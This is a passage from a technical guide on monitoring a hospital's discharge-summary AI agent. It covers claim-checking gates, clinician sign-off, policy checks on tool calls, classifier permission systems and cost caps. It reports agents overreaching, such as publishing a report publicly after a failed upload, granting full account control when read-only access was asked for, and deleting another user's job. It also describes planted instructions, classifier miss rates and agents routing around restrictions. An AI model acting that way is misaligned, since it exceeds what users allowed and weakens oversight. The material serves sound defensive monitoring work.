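A gate can instead rewrite the claim and check it again. In Tortus's "Dynamic" mode, software proposes edits for up to a fixed number of errors per note and applies each edit only if it passes the same checks that found the error. A "Complete" mode makes more elaborate edits and takes longer. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes a similar step. One model flags a claim and gives its reasoning, and a second system corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm. In Abridge's example, a patient says he takes Prozac, then corrects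 himself to Lexapro. The first draft lists Prozac, and the system changes it to Lexapro before the clinician sees the note.

Silent rewriting can hide a disagreement that the clinician needs to know about. Suppose the doctor decided this morning to raise the apixaban dose to 5 mg but has not yet updated the chart. Rewriting the draft to match the chart would replace the intended dose with the old 2.5 mg, and nobody would learn that the sources disagreed. A rewritten claim can also pass because it has become vague. A checker would find little to contradict in "She started apixaban at an appropriate dose," but the next doctor could not learn the dose from it. The second system can also dismiss a correct flag, so the hospital should log dismissals and have a clinician read a sample.

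Both companies publish their own performance figures. Tortus ran its system on more than 150,000 consultations whose notes contained detected errors, without changing what clinicians received. It reports that the system resolved every detected error in 81% of those notes and removed 92.7% of 193,410 errors. These results are inconsistent if they cover the same notes, because at least 28,500 notes would still have an error but only about 14,100 errors would remain. The same software found the errors and approved the corrections, so neither figure includes errors it cannot detect. Tortus does not report how much correct information the system deleted.

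Abridge reports that its detector caught 97% of unsupported claims on an internal benchmark, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. It gives no false-positive rate, so readers can't tell how many supported claims the detector would send for correction. The result also covers only detection, not how often the corrections were right.

Flagging the claim leaves the decision to the clinician, who may know something that isn't in the record. But in the earlier example, each draft would carry an average of 2.3 flags, and only about 15% of them would be correct. Clinicians who keep finding nothing wrong will probably start to dismiss flags without reading the evidence. They may also assume the unflagged text has been verified, although the checker missed 40 unsupported claims that day.

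Some reviewers may make the opposite mistake and agree with every flag. In the scribe audit, two clinicians judged samples of the findings without knowing which ones the panel had accepted. They upheld 32 of the 33 accepted findings, but also all 13 rejected ones. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether nearly all the flagged errors were real or whether clinicians tend to agree with whatever they are asked to check. The same worry arises in the next section, which describes an experiment on people who approve dangerous commands.

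Finally, the gate can block the draft until someone resolves the claim. This gives the strongest protection against a detected error, but it delays the discharge, and staff who wait too often will write summaries without the agent. Blocking every flagged draft would be unworkable because, if flags fall independently on 5.85% of claims, about 91% of drafts with 40 claims will have at least one.

Holds become practical when they cover fewer claims and use a more precise check. Suppose 10 of the 40 claims concern doses, allergies and other matters where an error could do serious harm. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the gate would wrongly hold about 40% of drafts in which all ten claims are sound. If fixed rules lower the false-positive rate to 0.5%, the share falls to about 5%, or roughly 50 drafts a day.

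### Whether the signer catches the rest

Official guidance relies on the clinician to catch what software misses. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells staff they are "professionally responsible" for information that scribes collect on their behalf. NHS England has also warned that general practices may still be liable for negligence claims arising from AI, according to Pulse's *GP liability warning as health secretary pushes use of AI in NHS*.

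According to Fox and colleagues, a scribe that summarises a consultation is not a medical device in Great Britain as long as a clinician reviews the summary. They add that NHS England requires organisations to obtain the supplier's error rates and to keep auditing their own notes. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, is about scribes and applies only in England, so a hospital whose agent drafts from existing records should check which rules apply.

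There is little direct evidence that signers catch errors in AI drafts. The scribe audit counted errors in the notes but did not test whether a clinician would have found them. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's preprint in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the automated reviewer's findings may have been false alarms, so the gap does not show exactly how much the clinicians missed.

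*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) offers indirect evidence from Kenya, because it studied decision support rather than note drafting. Clinicians at 16 clinics wrote their own notes and could press a button to get advice from GPT-4o, which they were free to ignore. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these records. They judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 encounters and judged that 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final documentation, 25 fully and 42 partly. In 62% of all encounters, the clinician made no change in response to the advice.

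Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice (58%) than on beneficial advice (22%). That comparison is weaker than it looks, because in most of the cases with major safety concerns the model had failed to object to something, such as an incorrect treatment the clinician had already written down. Such a treatment would appear in the final notes whether or not the clinician read the advice. When the researchers re-examined these cases, they also found that many were judgement calls. Follow-up reviews found that no patient had come to harm.

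The 62% may be more relevant to a signature gate, because a clinician who changes nothing in an AI draft accepts every error in it, whereas a Kenyan clinician who ignored the advice kept it out of the record. Many of the Kenyan notes needed no correction, so the figure does not measure carelessness, but it does show that clinicians often keep the text they already have.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same clinics that tested something closer to marking claims. The software gave advice automatically and raised a red alert when something in the notes looked wrong or harmful. Expert reviewers examined 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The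 reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so even prominent and mostly sound warnings didn't reliably lead to the right action. Across all 9,691 patients in the trial, the software made no significant difference to treatment failure, and reviewers found no sign that it had caused harm.

The hospital can measure how well its signers catch errors by planting some in old drafts and asking them to review the drafts at normal speed. The test should include omissions, since people may be better than software at finding them. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier planted-error study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors. Signing times are easier to collect, and they can show that a draft wasn't fully read, as when someone signs one with 40 claims after five seconds.

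### What the clinician sees and signs

The gate should show the source beside each flagged claim so that the clinician does not have to search the record. The CREOLA review screen highlights the transcript sentences that most closely match the text under review, and Abridge's Linked Evidence feature takes clinicians to the source of each summary. But the closest match can mislead, as the ward note does for the apixaban dose, so the gate should also show the chart entry that contradicts the claim, with the date and type of both sources.

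A verdict applies only to the text that the checker read. If the clinician changes "2.5 mg" to "25 mg" just before signing, the earlier verdict no longer applies. The gate can detect such changes with a hash, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one character does. It stores the hash with the verdicts, recalculates it when the clinician signs, and holds the draft for another check if the two codes differ. The stored verdict should also identify the versions of the source documents, because a new blood result can make a correct claim out of date while the draft waits.

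After an edit, the checker can recheck only the changed sentences and any that depend on them, which keeps the wait short. It will sometimes flag a statement a clinician has just added from a bedside conversation, a weakness that VeriFact also has. The clinician should be able to keep such a statement by naming its source. The record then shows that a person vouched for the claim and that the checker found no support for it.

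Ranking claims by possible harm shows the clinician which to check first. Asgari and colleagues combine the likelihood of an error with its consequences, which range from minor injury or inconvenience to the death of several patients. Abridge grades severity on three levels, separately from how well the source supports the claim. It treats errors that affect care as most severe when they are hard to notice, such as a slightly wrong dose. A hospital could turn these ideas into a policy like the one below.

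| Possible harm | The record contradicts the claim | The record does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| High, such as a dose or an allergy | Hold the draft until the clinician corrects the claim or gives a reason to keep it | Hold the draft until the clinician names a source |
| Moderate, such as the date of a scan | Mark the claim and suggest a correction | Mark the claim |
| Low, such as a remark about appetite | Suggest a correction | Suggest deletion |

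The hospital needs written rules for these grades. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the severity of the same facts without a rubric, the models agreed barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). With a written rubric, another pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set of facts. For the highest level, a fixed list of subjects is safer than a model's judgement, because a fact about a dose should be graded high-harm every time.

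### Alarms for unsupported claims

If a record contains a high-harm unsupported claim, the system should hold the record at once and notify the clinician who is due to sign it. It does not need to page an engineer, because one wrong dose in 1,000 drafts is weak evidence that the agent has changed.

The team that runs the agent should be told when the rate of unsupported claims rises, and should track the rate separately for each model version and type of note. Suppose 100 of the day's 1,000 drafts use a new surgical template, and their rate rises from 1% to 4% while the others stay at 1%. The overall rate would rise only to 1.3%, which could pass for normal variation. The team should calculate the rate from the agent's drafts before the gate corrects them. Otherwise the agent could get worse without the rate rising, because the gate would delete more of its text. The checker's instructions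 also need to stay the same during any comparison. In the scribe audit, one model confirmed 9.3% of proposed errors under one instruction and 79.0% under a more lenient one, with no change to the notes.

An unsupported claim found after signature is an incident, even if the patient wasn't harmed. Staff should correct the record and contact everyone who received the summary, because the patient's next doctor may already be acting on the claim. The team then uses the stored verdicts and hashes to trace how the claim got through. If the checker marked it as supported, the team adds the case to the checker's test set. If the clinician dismissed a correct flag, the team reviews how the screen presented the evidence and how many false alarms appeared alongside the flag. If the hash doesn't match the signed text, that suggests a fault in the gate, and the team should search for other summaries that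 passed through with the same mismatch.

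## Counting attempts at disallowed tool calls

Tool calls can take effect before the clinician signs anything, so only the policy check can stop a harmful one. The calls it denies are disallowed attempts, and they are worth counting even though they never ran.

### From proposed call to verdict

Suppose the discharge agent proposes to book a follow-up appointment for a patient on 12 March. The policy check receives the call before the booking software does. It confirms that the call came from the discharge agent, in a run that a clinician started. It then checks whether the agent is allowed to use the booking tool. An agent that drafts summaries may need to book appointments, but it has no reason to change prescriptions. Next, it checks the call's arguments. The patient must be the one named in the original request, and the date must fall within, say, 90 days of discharge. A quota can also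 limit each run to two bookings.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a design for this kind of check. A signed document lists the tools an agent may use, the limits on each argument, and whether a matching call goes ahead, waits for a person or fails. The check denies anything the document does not cover, including unknown tools and expired permissions. The limits are kept simple, such as an exact value or a numeric range, so that the log can record which condition a call failed. The check does not use a language model to make its decisions. The system is still being built, and Racioppi reports no measurements. He acknowledges that a call can meet every condition and still be unwise.

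Fixed rules can't express many of the limits that organisations want. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security rules that developers had written in ordinary language for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code's built-in permission controls could enforce 16.6% of these rules according to an automated classifier, and human labels showed that this estimate was too high. The controls can't enforce "never commit secrets", for example, because they match commands, file paths and domains rather than file contents. A hospital rule such as "share only what the next doctor needs" has the same problem.

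A classifier, here a second language model that reads the request and the proposed call, can judge these cases. Fixed rules should still run first, because they are fast and give the same answer every time. Their denials should also be final, as in Anthropic's Claude Code, where deny rules run before the classifier and it cannot override them. Allow rules need more care, because a rule that approves a tool without limiting its arguments can let a harmful call run without the classifier checking it. The hospital's rule for "get medications" should approve the tool only for the patient in the request.

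After a denial, the agent receives the reason and can carry on with the draft. If the check sends the call to a person, the run waits.

### What a denied attempt reveals

A denied attempt is a warning about other runs, in which the same agent may propose a similar action through a tool with looser rules. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two attempts inside the company that a classifier blocked. In one, Claude Code failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the cloud account.

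Confirmed denials also help estimate how many harmful calls got through. Suppose the hospital's check stops 83% of harmful calls and staff confirm that five of the week's denials were correct. About one more harmful call probably went ahead, because 5 × 17 ÷ 83 is roughly 1. The estimate is rough with so few cases, but it is a reason to search the allowed calls for any like the five that were denied.

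A denied call can also affect the rest of the run. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, with and without security restrictions that the agents hadn't been told about. On the 82 tasks that were still solvable under the strictest restrictions, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. When agents succeeded despite restrictions, they used 14% more tool calls and 26% more tokens than they had on the same tasks without them. Agents rarely gave up early. A closer study of two tasks attributed 97% of the overhead to agents building an alternative, for example by compiling missing software or finding substitute data.

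Substitute data could be dangerous in a discharge summary. If the policy check denies a request for the latest blood results, the agent may copy older figures from a ward note and finish the draft. The claim checker could then find the same note and mark the older figures as supported. The clinician's screen should list any requests for patient data that the policy check denied during the run.

### Four causes

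Denials often have causes other than a dangerous agent, such as an out-of-date policy or a typing error by the agent. The hospital needs to know the cause before it can decide what to fix.

| Cause | Example | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing permission | The laboratory renames its results tool, but the policy still lists the old name | One rule denies the same tool in many runs, starting with a software or policy change |
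| Malformed call | The agent leaves out the patient's identifier | The call failed a format check, and a corrected call soon passed |
| Overreach in pursuit of the task | The agent tries to change a prescription because the chart and the ward note disagree | The call is valid, but its tool or target goes beyond the request |
| Instructions planted in content | A scanned letter contains text that tells the agent to send the record to an outside address | The target first appears in something the agent read shortly before the call |

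Missing permissions probably account for many denials when an organisation first enforces a policy. Davidovich and colleagues checked whether each task's standard solution still worked under the strictest restrictions. Where it did, 14.4% of trials had at least one blocked action. The share rose to 51.6% where only a different solution worked, and to 67.8% where the restrictions made the task impossible. Before changing a policy, the hospital can run a similar check by passing the tool calls from old, correct drafts through the new rules without executing them. Any denial then points to a permission the agent needs. Anthropic says that repeated denials for one destination in production usually mean the classifier lacks information about the organisation's own systems.

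Overreach is harder to recognise because the agent is trying to help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the example of a user who wrote "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else. Comparing the call's target with the user's request would reveal the mismatch. The log alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent misunderstood who owned the job or went too far, so someone has to read the trace. Anthropic also lists a model pursuing its own goal as a possible cause of dangerous actions, but says it does not currently see this in practice.

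To recognise planted instructions, the hospital needs to log what the agent read before the call and where that text came from. A match between the call and the text is only a clue, since an agent may have a good reason to use an address from a letter. Denials also understate how often planted instructions reach the agent, because a model that ignores them never proposes the forbidden call. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios with planted instructions ten times each. Anthropic, which commissioned the test, reports that on average 0.09% of attacks succeeded against its latest models, even with permission checks turned off. The hospital should scan tool results for planted instructions and count them separately from denials.

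The table works only if the log has enough detail. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, Claude Code records the tool, the call's identifier, whether the call was accepted or rejected, and whether the configuration, a custom script or a person made that decision. The "config" label doesn't show which rule matched. Claude Code records the arguments only if the organisation turns this on. Anthropic documents two other useful fields for its agent Cowork, the classifier's verdict and the category of rule it applied. The verdict can be "allow", "block", "no_verdict" or "unavailable". The last two mean that the check failed to reach an answer, and Cowork denies the call in those cases too. Without the verdict field, a classifier outage would look like a sudden rise in disallowed attempts.

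Besides the fields already in its traces, the hospital should therefore record with each verdict which rule matched, the policy version, and whether a fixed rule, the classifier or a person decided.

### Attempts, runs, repeats and targets

No single count is enough, because one stuck run can produce as many denials as a fault that affects the whole hospital. Four counts together separate these cases:

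- **Attempts per 1,000 calls:** the number of denied calls, divided by the number of proposed calls and multiplied by 1,000.
- **Runs with at least one attempt:** the share of runs in which the policy check denied anything.
- **Repeats after a denial:** the number of times a run proposes the same action on the same target after the check has denied it.
- **Distinct forbidden targets:** the number of different records, tools or addresses that the agent tried to reach.

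Suppose on Monday one run proposes the same prescription change 18 times, and two other runs each make one denied call. On Tuesday, 20 runs each try once to open a new allergy database that is missing from the policy. Both days have 20 attempts in 10,000 calls, or 2 per 1,000. But Monday has 3 affected runs, 17 repeats and 3 targets, while Tuesday has 20 affected runs, no repeats and 1 target. On Monday the hospital should investigate the run with 18 attempts, and on Tuesday it should probably correct the policy. A run that tries to open 12 other patients' records once each would have no repeats, but its 12 distinct targets would stand out.

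Repeated attempts within a run are not independent. After the check denies a call, the agent may try again because it still needs the same information or is still following the same mistaken plan. The 18 attempts in Monday's run are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to 18. If the team treats them as independent, it will be far too confident that the agent's behaviour has changed.

The coding experiment shows how large this effect can be. Under the strictest policy, 675 of the 2,051 trials with complete logs had at least one blocked action. Davidovich and colleagues found an average of 10.5 network denials in trials that ran into the network restrictions, and 1.4 denials in trials that ran into the limits on administrator rights. Their figures imply about 5,800 denials in total, or 2.8 per trial. If those denials had been independent and spread evenly over the trials, about 94%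 of trials would have had at least one, rather than 33%.

Counting runs removes most of this distortion, but when one run of a task has a denied call, other runs of that task tend to have one too. Five of the 88 tasks with usable logs accounted for half of all denials. At the hospital, every run that uses a new surgical template could hit the same missing permission. When a run times out and the hospital repeats it, the second run may make the same denied call. Grouping the counts by decision, template and rule shows these clusters.

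### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published more about its policy check than most companies. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a person approves most commands that change files or use the network. In auto mode, a classifier reviews them instead. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code first applies fixed allow, ask and deny rules. It then approves read-only actions and edits in the user's working directory, with a few exceptions, and sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

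Anthropic built the classifier in two stages. The first outputs a single yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the second stage processes the same input again with written reasoning and can overturn the block. The expensive second stage therefore runs on only a small share of calls.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent's explanations from swaying the classifier toward approval, and it prevents text planted in a file from reaching the classifier directly. However, the classifier then has no way to check whether an identifier came from a database or the agent made it up, so a hospital would need a fixed rule to check patient identifiers.

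Anthropic measured both stages on three sets of calls:

| | Harmless calls blocked (10,000 real calls) | Harmful calls missed (52 real cases) | Harmful calls missed (1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only overturn blocks, so it reduces false alarms and adds misses. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday use, because the 52 cases came from real sessions in which the agent had overreached. It is also the least certain, because with only about nine misses in 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to tidy up a proposed code change does not give permission to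 overwrite its history. A discharge agent could make the same kind of mistake if it treated "prepare the discharge" as permission to cancel a scheduled scan.

These figures come from a classifier that ran on Sonnet 4.6. The current documentation lists Sonnet 5 as the default, so the rates may now differ. The figures also cover only coding by Anthropic's employees, so a hospital would have to measure its own rates.

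In auto mode, Claude Code stops relying on the classifier and asks the user again after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in total. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, 5,000 harmless calls that reach the classifier produce about 20 false denials. Anthropic says the total resets only when it reaches its own limit, so a long session can get there without a single harmful call. False denials can also trigger the limit of three in a row, because an agent that needs a blocked action is likely to try again and the classifier is likely to make the same mistake. If false denials were independent, the chance that any three given harmless calls would all be wrongly denied would be about 1 in 16 million. Three blocks in a row are therefore good evidence of a common cause, which may be a gap in the policy.

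At the same rate, a classifier that checked all 10,000 of the hospital's daily tool calls would wrongly deny about 40 of them. If three calls a day were harmful and the classifier stopped 83% of them, or 2.5 on average, only about 6% of its denials would be correct. Using fixed rules to settle nine out of ten harmless calls first would make denials a more reliable signal, cutting false denials to about 4 a day and raising the share of correct denials to about 38%.

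*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), published on Anthropic's website, reports that the payroll and HR software company Gusto found a denial in roughly 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate tasks. But false alarms alone could explain the result, depending on how long Gusto's sessions are. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked calls has a 10% chance of at least one false denial. Testing this explanation would require reading a sample of the denials and judging whether each was correct.

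### Approval fatigue

People who see many permission requests stop reading them, so asking a person about every uncertain call may not be safer than relying on a classifier. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. The company therefore tested what happens when a command is clearly dangerous.

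The study used 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research firm, who did coding work in a test environment. They knew that they were taking part in a study, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

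Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, or about 5%. It follows that both stopped 137 and both missed 110. Under these conditions, adding a routine human approval after auto mode would have helped very little.

Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, but some of the drop could come from differences between testers. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous prompt at random.

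The experiment has other limits. Anthropic sells auto mode, and it also designed the comparison and published the result. The testers weren't risking their own code, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The published results also omit how many harmless commands each side blocked, which matters because a program that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The result is therefore good evidence against relying on hurried approvals, but weaker evidence about a careful reviewer with a few important decisions to make. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

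A comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the severity. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have worked on different tasks. The comparison covers only flagged sessions, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use.

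People seem to pay attention when a question is rare and matters to them. The same users who reject 3% of individual permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. The hospital should therefore ask clinicians about very few calls. If 1% of its 10,000 daily calls needed approval, staff would face 100 questions a day, most of them about routine bookings. A rule could settle routine bookings automatically and send only unusual ones to a clinician. The screen should show the exact action, the patient, and the rule that triggered the question.

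Anthropic makes Manual mode the default for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health data, though their staff can still turn on auto mode. The experiment suggests that these organisations should monitor how staff respond to approval prompts rather than assume that staff review each request.

### Alarms for disallowed attempts

A single attempt at a high-harm action should alert a person at once. The hospital can write a short list of these actions, such as changing a prescription, opening the record of a patient who is not in the request, or sending patient data outside the hospital. The software should also pause the run, because if planted text caused the attempt, that text is still in the model's input and may influence the next call. The alert should include the proposed call, the rule that denied it, and what the agent had just read.

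This works only if most alarms are correct. Fixed rules can identify all three of these actions from the tool and its arguments, so they should produce few false alarms. A denial by the classifier is weaker evidence, and at 40 false denials a day, people would stop responding to each one. The hospital can save most classifier denials for daily review and send an immediate alert only when the classifier assigns the action to a category on the high-harm list. If a faulty policy update causes the same action to be denied in every run, the software should group the denials into one alert.

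Repeated denials should end the run. A discharge run makes only about ten tool calls, so a limit of 20 denials would almost never take effect. The hospital could end a run when the agent proposes the same denied action on the same target for a second time, or after any three denials in a row. A corrected version of a malformed call should not count as a repeat. When a run ends this way, the clinician needs a clear message that the draft is incomplete, so that someone can finish it by hand.

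The hospital's own software has to enforce this limit. According to Anthropic's engineering account, Claude Code terminates a run with no user present when it reaches the limit, but according to the company's current documentation, the run continues and only the blocked action fails. The discharge agent also runs with no user present, so a limit that relies on asking the user would not stop it. A circuit breaker, covered in a later section, can stop all runs if many of them reach the limit.

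Reports of a rise in attempts across runs should go to the team that maintains the agent and its policy. The team should track the share of runs with at least one attempt, separately for each rule and each version of the agent. Suppose the share rises from 0.3% to 2% on the day of a release. If one rule accounts for the increase, the release probably needs a permission that the policy doesn't grant. If the new attempts involve many different tools and patients, the team should consider restoring the previous version while it investigates. The section on thresholds explains the statistics of rare events, which determine how large a rise justifies an alarm.

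Calls that the check denied because it could not reach a verdict belong in a separate count. They are evidence that the check is failing, so alarms on that count should go to whoever runs the check.

### When the count is zero

The count of denied calls can fall to zero because a log field was renamed or because a dashboard counts the wrong event. Anthropic notes that a rejected call in Claude Code produces no "tool result" event, because the tool never ran. A dashboard built on those events would always show zero rejected calls, so it has to count the separate "tool decision" events instead.

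The hospital can detect missing records by comparing two totals. If the models proposed 10,000 tool calls, the policy check should have recorded 10,000 verdicts. A shortfall means some verdicts never reached the log or, worse, some calls never passed through the check. In their study of coding agents, Davidovich and colleagues also guarded against missing records by counting blocked actions only in trials with complete logs, which left 2,051 of the 3,204 trials under the strictest policy. With complete logs for 88 tasks, they could confirm that the agents hit no restriction in 14 of them.

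Rules that are too loose also produce a count of zero denials. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves certain shell commands in advance, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. Anthropic also found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. A low number of denials in such sessions is almost no evidence of how the agent behaved. Auto mode ignores the broadest of these rules for that reason.

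A regular test can expose both faults. Each day the hospital can send two calls for an invented patient through the policy check, one that the check must deny and one that it must allow. The denied call should appear in the log and on the dashboard within minutes, with a label that keeps it out of the real totals. In the coding experiment, the researchers ran similar tests before every trial and discarded the trial if any test failed.

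The classifier's false alarms can also help reveal a logging failure. If 1,000 harmless calls reach it each day and it wrongly denies 0.4% of them, a working system should record at least one denial on about 98% of days. Two days in a row without any would be a good reason to check the logging.

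## Limiting the cost of each decision

An agent can stay within its permissions, write an accurate draft and still cost ten times what it should. The hospital can notice this only if it knows what a summary normally costs, including spending on failed runs.

### Adding up one summary

A provider usually charges for each model call by counting three kinds of token:

cost of a model call = fresh input × its price + cached input × its price + output × its price

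Cached input is much cheaper than fresh input. Output has the highest price, and it normally includes the reasoning that a model produces before its answer. The calls then add up to the cost of a decision:

cost of a decision = model calls + tool charges + checker calls + the cost of any repeated runs

Tool charges are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the token counts. In IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*, Patrick Anderson of the consultancy Protiviti describes one question that leads Microsoft's Copilot to fetch sales figures from Salesforce and then open a ticket in ServiceNow. He pays for usage on all three services.

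Prices vary by model and change often. The examples below assume $3 per million tokens of fresh input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output.

### Why long runs cost so much

Each model call repeats the text of the earlier ones, so the input grows with every step. Suppose the starting prompt has P tokens and each step adds g tokens, made up of the model's tool call and the tool's result. The first call sends P tokens, the second P + g, the third P + 2g, and so on. Over n steps, with one model call each, this comes to:

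total input = nP + g·n(n−1)/2

The first term grows linearly with the number of steps, and the second grows roughly quadratically. With P = 5,000 and g = 1,500, a run of 10 steps sends 50,000 + 67,500 = 117,500 input tokens. A run of 40 steps sends 200,000 + 1,170,000 = 1,370,000, almost twelve times as many.

If caching works perfectly, the hospital pays the fresh price for the prompt and for each addition the first time the software sends it, and the cached price every time after that.

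| Input only | 10 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Total input tokens | 117,500 | 1,370,000 |
| Cost without caching | $0.35 | $4.11 |
| Fresh tokens with caching | 18,500 | 63,500 |
| Cached tokens | 99,000 | 1,306,500 |
| Cost with caching | $0.09 | $0.58 |

Caching cuts the input cost of the long run by 86%. The long run still costs almost seven times as much as the short one, because the amount of repeated text keeps growing. The table leaves out the extra fee that some providers charge to store text.

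A small mistake can turn caching off. Providers can usually reuse stored text only if the new input begins with exactly the same text, and they store text for a limited time. If a developer puts the current time at the top of the prompt, every call begins differently and the input for a 40-step run costs $4.11 again, although the agent behaves as before. The hospital should therefore track the cached share of its input, which is 84% for the short run in the table and 95% for the long one. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, reports similar levels in real runs, where 94% to 95% of the tokens that Claude Opus 5.5 processed were cached input.

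Shortening the history also saves money. In DAYJOB, the software asks the model to summarise older events once the history passes 240 events or the model's input limit. This requires an extra call, and the new text is not in the cache. The summary could also omit a detail that the agent needs later, such as a dose.

The hospital's normal run has eleven model calls. Suppose that each of the ten tool calls takes 300 output tokens and the draft takes 1,500. With caching, input and output together cost about 16 cents. The claim checker's judge adds 8 cents, by the earlier estimate, and querying the hospital's own databases is free. If 5% of runs time out near the end and restart, the restarts add an average of just under a cent per summary. Each summary then costs about 25 cents, so 1,000 summaries a day cost about $250.

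The checker accounts for about a third of that. Eric Syphard of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton told IT Brew that several customers had spent more on agents that observe other agents, and on storing the monitoring data, than on the original application. A hospital that leaves monitoring out of its cost per decision could miss a large part of the bill.

### What tasks cost in published studies

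Published costs range from about a cent to almost $15 per task. The agent from the first section that sorted home readings cost a median of $0.34 per case. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that looks for side effects of cancer treatment in clinical notes. It cost 2.1 cents per note with GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model.

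That system ran its detection and grading steps three times and used another model call to settle disagreements. Running each step once reduced the cost to 1.1 cents, but it also lowered the F1 score for detection, which combines precision and recall, from 0.92 to 0.78. If staff time costs $30 an hour, one cent buys 1.2 seconds of work, so the cheaper version saves money only if staff spend less than 1.2 seconds per note finding and correcting its extra mistakes. A chart of model costs would show the saving but not this extra work.

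Long tasks cost much more. DAYJOB has 130 tasks that would take a professional an average of 13.6 hours in healthcare and 16.6 hours in finance. Finley and colleagues at the data company Surge AI tested 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting on them. In healthcare, the cheapest combination cost an average of 2 cents per attempt and the most expensive cost $8.70. The finance tasks cost more, with averages between 4 cents and $14.76. These figures exclude the cost of the model that graded the work.

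Cost per attempt understates the cost of useful work when many attempts fail. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best results in healthcare, but only 24.7% of its attempts passed, so at $7.10 per attempt, each pass cost about $29. In finance, it cost $11.47 per attempt and 23.9% passed, or about $48 per pass. An attempt failed if it missed any one of dozens of criteria, and some failed attempts would still have saved a professional time. A higher price did not guarantee better work. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most expensive model and passed 9.6% of its healthcare attempts.

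These studies can help the hospital set a first budget, but they aren't enough to set a cap. They report averages or medians, and a cap has to leave room for the most expensive legitimate cases.

### How a hard cap works

A budget alert tells someone that money is running out, while a hard cap refuses the next call. The gateway between the agent and the provider can enforce the cap in four steps:

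1. It calculates the most that the next call could cost, using the fresh price for all the input and assuming the longest output that the call allows.
2. It refuses the call if that amount exceeds what is left of the budget.
3. Otherwise, it reserves the amount and sends the call.
4. When the reply arrives, it works out the actual cost from the token counts and returns the rest of the reserve to the budget.

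Suppose the hospital allows $1 per summary for the agent's model calls and budgets separately for the checker. A stuck run has made 40 calls, each with 300 output tokens. With caching, it has spent about $0.76, leaving $0.24. The next call's 65,000 input tokens could cost up to $0.195, and its output of up to 4,000 tokens could cost up to $0.06. The gateway refuses the call because it would have to reserve about $0.26.

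With caching and a short reply, that call would probably have cost only 3 cents. The reserve is deliberately high, so the run stops with almost a quarter of its budget unspent. Basing the reserve on cached prices would leave less unspent, but the run could then exceed its budget when the cache expired. The hospital should allow for this margin when it sets the cap.

The calculation also needs a limit on output, because otherwise a call has no clear maximum cost. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor*, tested models on 200 diagnostic cases from traditional Chinese medicine and found that even some frontier models produced reasoning that did not end. A single call can therefore waste money before any limit on steps applies.

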